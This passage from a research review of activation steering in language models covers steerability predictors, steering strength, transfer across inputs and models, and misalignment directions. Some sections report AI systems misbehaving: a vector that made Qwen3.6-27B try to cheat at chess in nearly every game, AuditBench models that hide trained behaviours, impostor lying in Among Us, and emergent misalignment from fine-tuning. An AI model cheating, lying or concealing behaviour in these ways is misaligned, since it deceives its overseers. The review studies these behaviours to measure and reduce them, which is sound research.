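The mean difference doesn't show how much the individual differences vary. Suppose two contrast pairs for one behaviour have the activation differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two pairs for another behaviour have (2, 5) and (2, −5). Both behaviours get the same steering vector, (2, 0). But the cosine similarity between the vector and each difference is 0.89 for the first behaviour and only 0.37 for the second, so the vector describes neither of the second behaviour's pairs well.

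Braun and colleagues found that this agreement predicts larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the six most steerable datasets, the individual differences pointed roughly the same way as the steering vector, while in the six least steerable they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to it.

A related predictor of how well steering works is how far apart activations with and without the behaviour lie along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues measured this with d′, the gap between the two groups' averages in units of their typical standard deviation. The groups formed tight, separate clusters where steering worked well and overlapped where it worked badly. Hundia and colleagues later used d′ to choose layers. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is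 too simple to approximate how the model represents the behaviour.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this idea on more models, using a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

The numerator is the squared length of the mean difference μ. Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the activations with and without the behaviour, and the trace Tr is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. For example, suppose μ = (4, 0) and both groups have a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 3 in the second. The ratio is 16 / (4 + 4) = 2, and d′ is 4. If the variance in the second dimension rises to 7, the ratio falls to 1 but d′ stays at 4, because d′ includes only the spread along the steering direction.

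This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability on held-out questions, across 38 multiple-choice datasets and different layers of six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Within each model, the correlation was between 0.69 and 0.82. Controlling for the layer lowered the overall correlation only to 0.74, so the ratio doesn't just pick out the layers where all behaviours are easy to steer. The average agreement between individual differences and the steering vector predicted steerability almost as well. A correlation of 0.76 still leaves about 42% of the variation in steerability unexplained.

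### What the signal-to-noise ratio measures

To find out why the ratio predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai constructed artificial activations with a known behaviour direction. Each activation is a sum of unit vectors that stand for features:

x = cv₀ + Σ bᵢvᵢ

The vector v₀ represents the behaviour, and its coefficient c is larger on average in activations with the behaviour. The coefficients bᵢ of the other features have the same distribution with or without the behaviour, and 20 to 120 of them are non-zero at a time. In each of 6,000 runs, the researchers computed the mean difference from 400 contrast pairs and compared it with v₀.

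The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between the mean difference and v₀. Its correlation with the number of active features was much weaker (−0.33), and its correlation with the overlap between features was practically zero. In this setting, a high ratio therefore means the mean difference points in the right direction.

This explains less about real models than it seems to. In the artificial data, the mean difference misses v₀ only by chance, since the other features would cancel out with enough pairs. Suppose the squared gap between the group averages is a thousandth of the total variance, Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋. With 400 pairs, the expected squared error is a 400th of the total variance, or 2.5 times the squared gap, so the cosine similarity with v₀ is only about 0.53. But chance errors this large would make vectors from different samples disagree,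 and Braun and colleagues found that they hardly differed. In real data, a poor direction more likely comes from features that regularly accompany the behaviour, or from a behaviour that has no single direction, and more pairs of the same kind would not fix either problem.

### Predicting success from the output

The logit lens can help predict which concepts are steerable, as well as which layer is best. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measures how often the lens's top word at each layer is the right answer. In five models, the accuracy at the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, across 24 concepts with two possible answers each. For example, steering worked well for continents, where the accuracy was about 0.7, but had almost no effect for odd versus even numbers, where it was below 0.05.

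Billa also found that a model can contain information that the mean difference cannot use. For geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, a small nonlinear network recovered the right answer from an intermediate activation every time, while the logit lens recovered it only 28% of the time at its best layer. Across a less carefully matched set of concepts, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. Nadaf's experiments also showed that steering sometimes works even when the right answer does not appear in the logit lens at any layer. A low logit lens score therefore suggests that steering may fail but does not prove that it will.

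None of these measures identifies which inputs a vector will fail on. Hundia and colleagues tried to detect individual failures after steering. They ran the unsteered model on the prompt together with the steered answer, projected the activation onto the mean difference, and checked which side of the midpoint it fell on. They scored this check with a correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The coefficient was 0.92 to 1.00 for the three behaviours with high separation (a d′ of about 5 to 10), but −0.07 to 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy, where d′ was about 2. Results on free-form replies were inconsistent.

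### A study in which separation did not predict success

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict these findings. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of scientists, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies. The separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of only −0.045 with the steering score, so they concluded that separation has negligible value as a predictor.

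The two studies differ in nearly every respect:

| | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Squared gap divided by spread | Gap, not divided by spread |
| Test | Multiple choice | Free-form replies |
| Outcome | Slope of the logit difference | Judge's score for the behaviour |
| Layers | Many | One |
| Correlation | 0.76 | −0.045 |

The choice of predictor matters most. Bas and Novak describe their measure inconsistently, in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the judge's scores for the example texts. Neither version accounts for the spread within each group, and a large gap between activations predicts little if they are also widely scattered. Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested the squared length of the mean difference by itself, on personality datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that Bas and Novak used, its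 correlation with steerability was −0.03, while the full ratio reached 0.70.

Length alone predicted steerability in the Qwen and Gemma models, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.72, and even in Llama 3.1 8B its rank correlation with steerability was 0.49 across all layers. The outcomes are also hard to compare because Bas and Novak used the score after steering instead of the change steering caused, so a behaviour the model already shows can score well even if the vector does nothing. The two results don't conflict, but neither study tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio can predict which behaviours are steerable in free-form replies.

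### Traits and facts

Bas and Novak also compared steering with prompting, and found that the gap between the two depended strongly on the kind of behaviour. The table gives average scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
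| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A steering vector seems able to strengthen a general disposition but not to supply the facts needed for a convincing Marie Curie. The model evidently contains enough information about her, since prompting works well. The later layers can use a name in the prompt to retrieve those facts, whereas a vector averaged over a few prompts may carry only a general style.

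The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate comparison across steering strengths, stock characters and formatting habits reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both the table and this comparison. The largest gain over prompting was for hallucination, at more than 60 points, but the steered replies averaged only 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Hundia and colleagues warn that a judge can mistake incoherent text for hallucination, so some of that gain may not be real.

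### Too little and too much strength

As steering gets stronger, the behaviour usually becomes more pronounced up to a point and then fades, in an inverted U. Cao and colleagues' misalignment vector followed this pattern, as did most of the 50 behaviours Bas and Novak tested. The behaviour peaked at low to moderate strengths, while coherence and relevance fell as steering got stronger. Some formatting habits were an exception, and stronger steering worked better for them.

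The rescaling described in the previous section is one reason for the decline. If the added vector is ten times as long as the activation, the original features shrink to about a tenth of their usual size, and little information from the prompt remains. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses this in a simplified model of next-word prediction. Beyond some strength, the probability concentrates on a few words or the output no longer depends on the prompt. Experimenters can find this limit first and then test only strengths below it.

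The usable range of strengths also depends on the number of examples used to make the vector. For a "vegan" persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from more examples could be made stronger before the replies deteriorated. This may be because a small sample leaves random errors in the vector, and a higher strength multiplies those errors along with the useful part.

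Raj tested how well experimenters can choose a safe steering strength in advance. For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, Raj looked for the most effective strength that lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point on each of three general benchmarks, allowing for statistical uncertainty. In 32 cases, the best choice was not to steer. Of the other 24 settings, 23 changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 clearly stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings passed both tests. Some settings may have failed the 1-point limit partly because the benchmarks were too small to measure such a small loss precisely.

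### From multiple-choice scores to written replies

Most of the evidence on anti-steerable inputs comes from multiple-choice questions, but people mostly want to steer the text a model writes. Tan and colleagues defend using multiple-choice questions by citing earlier work in which multiple-choice and open-ended results generally agreed. They also note that once a model has begun its reply with A or B, the rest usually fits that answer. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) argues that such scores, including Tan and colleagues', don't capture steering in open-ended text. According to Bas and Novak, the paper's stricter tests found mean-difference vectors less effective than earlier studies had reported.

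The logit difference can also rise while the text gets worse. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts hardly responded at ordinary strengths. (The paper calls these prompts anti-steerable, although they resist steering rather than move the wrong way.) A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. This would have counted as reliable steering on a multiple-choice test.

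Comparisons between methods seem to carry over better from multiple choice to free-form replies. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that the mean difference did best on most datasets in both formats. But a method can rank first in both and still fail for particular behaviours in one of them.

Raj's results show how much this varies. After choosing the vectors and strengths on multiple-choice questions, Raj applied them to 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour in all four models. A judge that didn't know which replies came from steering scored the behaviour from 0 to 4:

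| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. It could reduce refusal but not increase it, and hallucination went up slightly whether Raj added or subtracted the vector.

Raj's failure to control hallucination may be due more to the vectors than to free-form text. Hundia and colleagues strongly increased hallucination using vectors averaged over written replies. They could also steer harder, because they required only that the replies stay fluent, while Raj limited the loss on general benchmarks. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

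Written replies can also fail in ways that don't show up in single-letter answers. In 12 of Raj's 288 comparisons, at least one reply was unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and Raj had to leave these comparisons out of the scores. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven with the refusal vector subtracted and five with the hallucination vector added.

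## How well does steering carry over to new kinds of input?

Steering often still works when the instructions, the task or the length of the conversation changes, though usually less well than on familiar inputs. Directions for general tendencies, such as honesty or readiness to use a tool, have carried over best. Vectors meant to make a model compute a particular function have carried over worst. One such vector was as accurate as a fine-tuned model on familiar numbers, but lost most of its accuracy when the experimenters added 0.5 to each number.

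### Changed instructions

The first section mentioned that Tan and colleagues steered models whose prompts contained an added instruction. For each of their 40 datasets, they wrote one sentence that calls for the behaviour and one that calls for its opposite. For a dataset on whether the model thinks humans are watching it, one sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" and the other left out "not". They tested four combinations:

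| Instruction when making the vector | Instruction when steering |
|---|---|
| None | User's message calls for the behaviour |
| None | User's message calls for the opposite |
| System prompt calls for the behaviour | User's message calls for the opposite |
| System prompt calls for the opposite | User's message calls for the behaviour |

A vector might do badly under the new instruction because it doesn't carry over, or because steering is hard there with any vector. To separate the two, Tan and colleagues compare the old vector with one made under the new instruction:

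relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)

Here v_A and v_B are the vectors made under the old instruction A and the new instruction B, and s(v, B) is the steerability of v on questions with instruction B. If the old vector has a steerability of 1.5 on these questions and the new one has 2, the relative steerability is 0.75. They gave all the vectors the same length, since a longer vector would otherwise seem to carry over better. They also left out cases where v_B had a steerability below 0.25, because dividing by a small number turns noise into large ratios. A relative steerability of 1 means only that the old vector works as well as the new one, even if neither works well.

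Behaviours that were easy to steer under the ordinary prompt mostly stayed easy to steer under the new instructions. The rank correlation between steerability in the two settings was 0.89 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.69 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. But a rank correlation only compares orderings, so it would be perfect even if every steerability fell by half. Steerability fell on average, especially in Qwen, and a few datasets did much worse. It did not become more variable between inputs, perhaps because weaker effects also vary less.

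Braun found a similar pattern with vectors made from seven kinds of prompt. Behaviours that responded well to vectors from one kind tended to respond well to vectors from the others, so how well steering works seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the wording of the prompts.

Steering vectors tended to transfer less well when the new instruction had changed the unsteered model's behaviour a lot, and these cases matter most in practice. The rank correlation between the size of this change and relative steerability was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. These correlations account for only about 7% and 21% of the variation in ranks, so a large change in behaviour is a poor predictor of whether a particular vector will fail.

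The change in behaviour was a much better predictor of the similarity between the old and new vectors, with correlations of −0.63 and −0.86. A new instruction can therefore change the vector considerably without making the old one useless. This fits earlier evidence that many different vectors can produce the same behaviour.

### Predicting a random network

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a steering vector on a much harder task. They built a tiny neural network (420 parameters) with random weights, which turns four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four other numbers, and had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predict its outputs. No language model can have seen this network's function in pretraining.

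They taught the function to the language model in three ways:

- Teacher: they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 50,000 examples of the network's inputs and outputs.
- Student: they fine-tuned another copy of the original model to match the teacher's next-word probabilities on word lists and everyday instructions, after removing digits and words connected with the task. It still picked up part of the function, an effect that researchers call subliminal learning.
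- Steering vector: they left the weights alone and trained one vector of 2,048 numbers on 48,000 of the teacher's examples. They added it at layer 14, at the last token of the prompt.

They scored each one with R², which compares its errors with those of always giving the average answer:

R² = 1 − Σ(prediction − truth)² / Σ(average − truth)²

The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. A linear baseline, which fits each output as a weighted sum of the four inputs without using a language model, scored 0.27. A predictor must therefore capture some of the function's nonlinearity to score higher.

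| Inputs | Linear baseline | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New whole numbers | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| The same numbers plus 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| The same numbers written as words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The vector did as well as the student on whole numbers but much worse on the other inputs. Adding 0.5 hardly extends the range of the numbers, since nearly all the new values lie between ones used in training, and the linear baseline does as well on them as before. The change is mostly in how the language model represents the numbers. "12.5" and "twelve" consist of different tokens from "12" and produce different activations.

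Such inputs are also hard for a fine-tuned model. With 0.5 added, the teacher and the student each lost about a quarter of their R², but the vector lost nearly three-quarters. Some of the vector's loss comes from a minority of very bad answers, because R² squares the errors. The vector's average absolute error was 4.45, about the same as the linear baseline's 4.48, while the student's was 4.14.

The student is an imperfect comparison for the vector, because the vector trained directly on the task and the student never saw it. The vector may have become tied to the exact format of its examples. But the teacher trained on nearly the same examples and kept most of its accuracy, so narrow data alone does not explain the vector's failure. The steering results also cover only one random network, the one on which subliminal learning worked best. On two others, the students scored slightly below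 the linear baseline even on whole numbers.

### Counting letters

In the second task in *Beyond Owls*, the model had to count how often a given letter appears in a list of 11 to 13 words, which it could already do to some extent. The correct answers ranged from 0 to 10, and each was equally common in the test.

| | Answers from 0 to 10 | Answers from 11 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.3% | 0.1% |
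| Steering vector | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| Best student | 59.8% | 11.1% |

With the vector, the model's accuracy rose greatly, to 48.8%, on questions with answers in the familiar range, but it got none of the 1,500 questions with larger answers right. The 48.8% may be slightly too high, because Dubiński and colleagues also used the familiar-range questions to choose the vector's settings.

The vector may have scored zero because no training example had an answer above 10, and training made it favour the answers in those examples, in addition to whatever it did for counting. But the student's teacher was trained on the same range, and the student still got 11.1% of the larger counts right, so fine-tuning evidently passed on something more general than a preference for certain answers.

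The training method does not always produce narrow vectors. Dubiński and colleagues took it from Wang and colleagues, whose vectors for risky choices also changed how a model described its own attitude to risk. The model already had a concept of risk, which could connect the two tasks. There was no such concept for the random network's function, so the vector could only approximate that function using whatever the later layers could compute.

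### An honesty direction in four new settings

The most successful transfer so far comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They made an honesty direction for Llama-3.3-70B from just 50 scenarios. In each, the system prompt told the model that it had made a particular mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and ended with an instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. A user then asked about the mistake. They averaged the activations over each reply and trained a linear classifier to tell honest replies from dishonest ones. The classifier's direction was close to the difference between the mean activations for honest and dishonest replies, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 across layers.

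They steered in three ways. One was ordinary addition. The other two leave a token alone unless its projection onto the unit direction v is below a threshold τ, which comes from the classifier. One of these raises the projection to a fixed target s:

h′ = h + (s − h·v)v

The other reflects it across the threshold, with a strength α:

h′ = h + 2α(τ − h·v)v

With τ = 0, s = 5 and α = 1, the first rule moves a token at −1 to 5, and the second moves it to 1. Neither rule moves a token at 2. In practice they used α = 4, which moves a token from below the threshold to seven times as far above it.

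A judge model scored the replies to new scenarios of the same kind for honesty, out of 100. The average was 24 when the prompt asked for deflection and 93 when it asked for the truth. Steering the deflecting model raised its average to 75 with addition, 77 with the target and 62 with reflection.

Herbster and colleagues then kept the direction, layer, strengths and threshold fixed in four quite different settings:

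- MASK is a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. The score is the share of honest answers.
- *Among Us* is a game in which two impostors must lie to the other players, the crewmates, to win. Only the impostors were under steering, and the score is how often the crewmates won.
- AuditBench consists of models with a hidden trained behaviour that they won't admit to. The score is how often an investigating AI agent uncovered it, with steering as one of its tools.
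- The last setting was a Llama model with emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on risky financial data. The score is again the share of honest answers on MASK.

| Setting | No steering | Target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| *Among Us* | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| Emergent misalignment | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The AuditBench ranges cover two groups of models, and the range with steering covers both methods. Ordinary addition reached 77.1% on MASK, so the transfer doesn't depend on selecting tokens. The improvement on MASK was largest for questions about facts and smaller for some others, such as questions about statistics.

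Steering could raise the crewmates' win rate in *Among Us* by making the impostors play badly rather than by making them more honest. In tests by Herbster and colleagues, the target method lowered the model's MMLU score from 82.2 to 65.8 and reflection lowered it to 78.9, although they argue that these two selective methods don't reduce the model's abilities. The 80% win rate with reflection is therefore better evidence for an effect of honesty than the 95% win rate with the target method.

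The loss on MMLU is itself a failure of transfer, in which the threshold carried over to unfamiliar text less well than the direction did. The threshold came from honest and dishonest replies about mistakes, and in Llama, tokens from ordinary questions often fell near or below it. The target method pushed tokens below the threshold all the way to the target, although no dishonesty was involved. Reflection did less damage because it barely moves a token that is only just below the threshold.

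Not every honesty vector transfers this well. AuditBench had earlier tested a different one on the same models, and the discovery rate was 35–39%, slightly lower than without steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute the improvement to both their training scenarios and their way of applying the vector. In the model with emergent misalignment, honesty rose above its level before the fine-tuning, but the share of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to 24.2% with the target and 20.8% with reflection.

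### A vector for calling tools

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied a narrower decision, whether an AI agent answers a request in words or calls a tool, for example to run code. In Qwen3-8B, every tool call begins with the same special token, so the first token of the reply shows the model's decision. They found that changing one verb in a coding request often changed this decision. The model tended to call a tool when asked to "write" a function and to reply in words when asked to "discuss" it.

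They computed the mean difference from 300 such pairs, at the last token of the prompt in layer 24. On 200 new coding pairs, adding this vector always produced a tool call and subtracting it always prevented one. They then tried the vector on other kinds of request:

| New inputs | What they refitted | Calls prevented | Calls produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches, database queries and emails | Length of the vector | 100% | 100% |
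| Long telecom conversations (τ²-Bench) | Nothing | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Requests without an action verb | Nothing | 93.1% | – |

The perfect scores come from the easiest test. Its prompts used the same template as the coding prompts and again differed only in one verb, and Gong and colleagues set the vector's length using example pairs from each new domain. The telecom conversations were much less like the coding prompts, at 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long and with 16 to 43 tools available to the model. A random vector of the same length changed the decision in at most 1.5% of these cases, so even the 36.7% was an effect of the steering vector's direction.

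The vector also works on requests without an action verb, such as questions that begin "Is it true that" and remarks about something the user hasn't got round to doing. This suggests that it represents more than the verbs used to find it. It probably transfers well because it acts late in the model, on a decision that produces the same token whatever the task. Requests can lead to that decision in many ways, but the later layers only need the result.

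The experiments measured whether the model began a tool call, not whether it chose a suitable tool or used it correctly. Forcing a call where the model would have replied in words may often be pointless. The method also worked less well in some models. Gong and colleagues made a separate vector for each of seven models. The average success rate on web searches, database queries and emails was at least 87% in six of them but only 43% in Granite-3.3-8B. In that model, the vector also prevented 35.5% of the calls on requests without an action verb.

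### Slowing down robots

Steering has also carried over to new tasks in robotics, though the method that worked did not use a fixed vector. In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) steered two models, SmolVLA and π0.5, that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They tried to raise and lower the arm's speed and vertical movement in a simulator called LIBERO without stopping it from completing its task. Their main tests of transfer to new tasks slowed the arm down.

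The method pairs each activation collected from fast movements with activations from slow ones, keeping the total distance between pairs as small as possible. During a task, it finds the stored fast activation closest to the current one and moves the current activation halfway to the stored one's slow counterpart, so the push depends on the current activation. A classifier turns the steering off when the movement is already slow.

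LIBERO's tasks come in groups, such as handling different objects or reaching different goals. The method slowed both models significantly on tasks held out from the group used to make the map. It also worked when the map came from another group, although π0.5's slowdown on the varied goal tasks missed the 0.01 significance threshold (p = 0.032). On a group of longer tasks, it reduced the speed, but the success rate fell from 96% to 90%. Khayatan and colleagues made a new map for each set of training tasks, never using the test tasks, and kept the method's other settings the same. Maps made from several tasks had a more consistent effect than maps made from one.

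Fixed vectors did poorly in a separate comparison of steering methods, where attempts to speed the arm up and to slow it down often changed its speed in the same direction. A linear classifier could tell fast from slow activations almost perfectly in the part of the model that produces the movements. But Khayatan and colleagues conclude that shifting activations along a line cannot control speed, because the fast and slow activations form clouds of different shapes. Suppose the fast activations lie at 8, 12 and 16 and the slow ones at 3, 4 and 5. Subtracting 8 from the fast activations makes the averages match but gives 0, 4 and 8, two of which are outside the slow range.

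The experiments do not fully support this conclusion. Khayatan and colleagues tested the mean difference only in the part of the model that processes images and text. In the part where their own method worked, they instead tested a direction that predicts speed. Such directions often steer badly even when the mean difference steers well, so the mean difference might have done better there.

### Local and global linearity

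One explanation for all this uneven transfer is that the best direction for a behaviour depends on the input. For a small push along a vector v, a behaviour score m(h), such as the logit difference, follows the same approximation as the output scores did earlier:

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α(g·v)

where g is the behaviour's sensitivity at h, meaning the direction in which the score rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Every smooth function has this property, because even a strongly curved surface looks flat from close up. This is local linearity. Global linearity requires g to be the same at every activation, and only then does a vector that works on some inputs have to work on all of them. As Tan and colleagues point out, success on familiar inputs is evidence only of local linearity.

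Suppose that an experimenter makes the vector v = (1, 0) from inputs on which the sensitivity is also (1, 0), then tries it on two new kinds of input:

| Inputs | Sensitivity | Effect of adding v |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (1, 0) | 1 |
| New, first kind | (0.2, 0.98) | 0.2 |
| New, second kind | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 |

The behaviour is equally easy to change in all three cases, since each sensitivity has a length of about 1. But v has only a fifth of its usual effect on the first kind of new input, and it moves the behaviour the wrong way on the second. Increasing the strength to 3v does not help, since the effects become 3, 0.6 and −1.5.

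A vector made from all three kinds of input would do better. The average of the sensitivities points along (0.35, 0.94), and a unit vector in that direction has effects of 0.35, 0.99 and 0.64. It is weaker than v on the familiar inputs but works on all three kinds. This may be why robot maps made from several tasks were more consistent. Averaging would not work if the last sensitivity were (−1, 0), because any vector that helped on the familiar inputs would then do equal harm on the others.

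The results on changed instructions fit this account. A new instruction moves the activations to another region, where the sensitivity may be different. Relative steerability measures how much of the best available effect the old vector still has there. The correlation with the unsteered behaviour was weak, which is consistent with the account because an instruction can change the score a lot without changing the sensitivity.

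The tool-call vector shows a milder version of the same problem. Its effect always had the right sign on average, but its size varied:

| Inputs | Intervention | Average change in the tool-call logit |
|---|---|---|
| Coding requests | Added | +7.39 |
| Coding requests | Subtracted | −7.48 |
| Telecom conversations | Added | +19.42 |
| Telecom conversations | Subtracted | −5.55 |
| Requests without an action verb | Subtracted | −9.95 |

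The same vector had an effect 3.5 times as large in one case as in another, so the sensitivity cannot be constant, but it was similar enough across these inputs for one direction to be useful. The outcome depends on both the size of the change and how close the model already was to the other choice. In the table, a rise of 19.42 failed to produce a call in 30% of cases, while a fall of 9.95 prevented 93.1% of calls.

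Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, looked for curvature in the activations themselves. For each of four behaviours, they trained networks to compress activations into short codes and reconstruct them. They then compared the straight-line distance between two codes with the length of the shortest path that stays close to real activations. For many pairs, this path was much longer, and the gap differed between behaviours. Their own steering method, which moves activations along curves, beat straight-line steering in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. On artificial data, its advantage grew with the curvature.

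The distance measurements are less conclusive than the steering results. Raval and colleagues measure the path in the units of the activations but the straight line in the units of the compressed codes, so a flat space would also give a ratio of 3 if the network stretched the codes threefold. The sensitivity can also be constant even when the data are curved. If all the activations lie on a circle and the behaviour score is the first coordinate, the sensitivity is (1, 0) everywhere. A fixed vector then changes the score by the same amount on every input, although it pushes the activations off the circle, which may cause other problems.

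### What a constant push cannot supply

Even perfect global linearity would not make every behaviour steerable. It means that adding a vector changes the score by the same amount on every input, but some behaviours need different changes on different inputs. Suppose a model's letter counts are 3 too low on a third of questions, correct on a third and 3 too high on the rest. Adding 3 to every answer corrects the first group but makes the second wrong, and no constant gets more than a third of the answers right.

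Honesty and tool calls don't have this problem. The content of an honest reply differs in every scenario, but the model already has the facts, and the vector only has to make it more likely to state them. With another vector from *Beyond Owls*, Qwen3.6-27B tried to cheat in nearly every game against a chess program, compared with 10.9% of games without steering. Cheating takes many steps that depend on the situation, but again the model could already carry them out.

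The random network is different because the model did not already have the function. The vector did more than shift the answers by a constant, because a constant shift could not have scored above the linear baseline. The later layers must have combined the vector with the numbers in the prompt, much as they combined a constant vector with the trigger in the backdoor experiment. But steering could only draw on what those layers could already compute, and the resulting approximation might easily depend on how the numbers are written. Fine-tuning can change the computation, which would explain why the teacher was more accurate and lost less of its accuracy on new inputs.

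A changed sensitivity could explain part of this failure too. Making a new vector from the new inputs would test this. If the new vector works, the behaviour was steerable and the old vector pointed the wrong way. If no vector works but fine-tuning does, adding a constant vector is not enough to produce the behaviour. Tan and colleagues made new vectors for every changed instruction, so their results are good evidence about directions. Dubiński and colleagues do not report training a vector on numbers with 0.5 added, or on a mixture of formats, so their experiment does not show how much of the loss came from the wrong direction and how much from the limits of steering.

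## Does a direction survive a change of model or further training?

A direction often keeps some of its effect when the model changes, but how much depends on the kind of change. When researchers fine-tune one base model on different harmful datasets, the resulting misalignment directions are similar if the datasets share a format but can be nearly unrelated otherwise. Directions for refusal and sentiment have carried over to other model families, but misalignment directions worked little better there than random ones. Further training often leaves an old direction usable but can also bring back a behaviour that steering had removed.

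### One base model, different harmful data

If training on insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice all made a model misbehave through the same direction, developers could find that direction once and ablate it in every fine-tuned version. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to Soligo and colleagues in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They report that Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in models trained on different datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

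The popular datasets on medicine, finance and extreme sports all consist of people asking for advice, so Li, Dai and colleagues added data in other formats, namely insecure code and chats in which the assistant has unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical and taste datasets as coding tasks. For example, a question about favourite music became a request for a function that returns the answer. The table compares the resulting misalignment directions within each base model.

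| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
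| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

In the Qwen results, rewriting the tastes as code lowered their similarity to medical advice from 0.80 to −0.12, although the content stayed the same. Changing the format also reduced how much misalignment the data caused, by 52.5% on average.

Models may misbehave for related reasons even when their directions have low similarity. The directions are mean differences, and Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, warn that such directions may also reflect the content or style of the replies. If a model trained on code tends to put code in its misaligned replies, part of its direction may point from prose to code.

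An ablation experiment tests the directions more directly. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned but coherent answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30%, so that direction accounted for much of the misbehaviour. Ablating the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%. This is good evidence against a universal misalignment direction, and a developer who treated the insecure-code direction as universal would have made this model worse.

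The size of the increase is harder to explain, because the two directions are almost perpendicular and ablating one should leave the other intact. One possibility is that the medical model's activations lie on the negative side of the insecure-code direction. If they average −3 there, ablation moves them to 0, a push of 3 towards the insecure-code kind of misalignment. Ablating any direction at that layer might also have weakened the model's safeguards, which could be tested by ablating a random direction. The experiment covers one base model and one pair of datasets.

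Models trained on advice seem to change in similar ways. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared how three advice datasets shifted the activations of Qwen2.5-14B. The similarity between the shifts was 0.90, against 0.11 for matched random adapters. For three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved activations along the model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions, while two random sets of five would share 0.07 heads on average.

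They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output:

| Training data | Misaligned replies | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each. None of the three models was trained on code, so the result doesn't conflict with the low similarities above.

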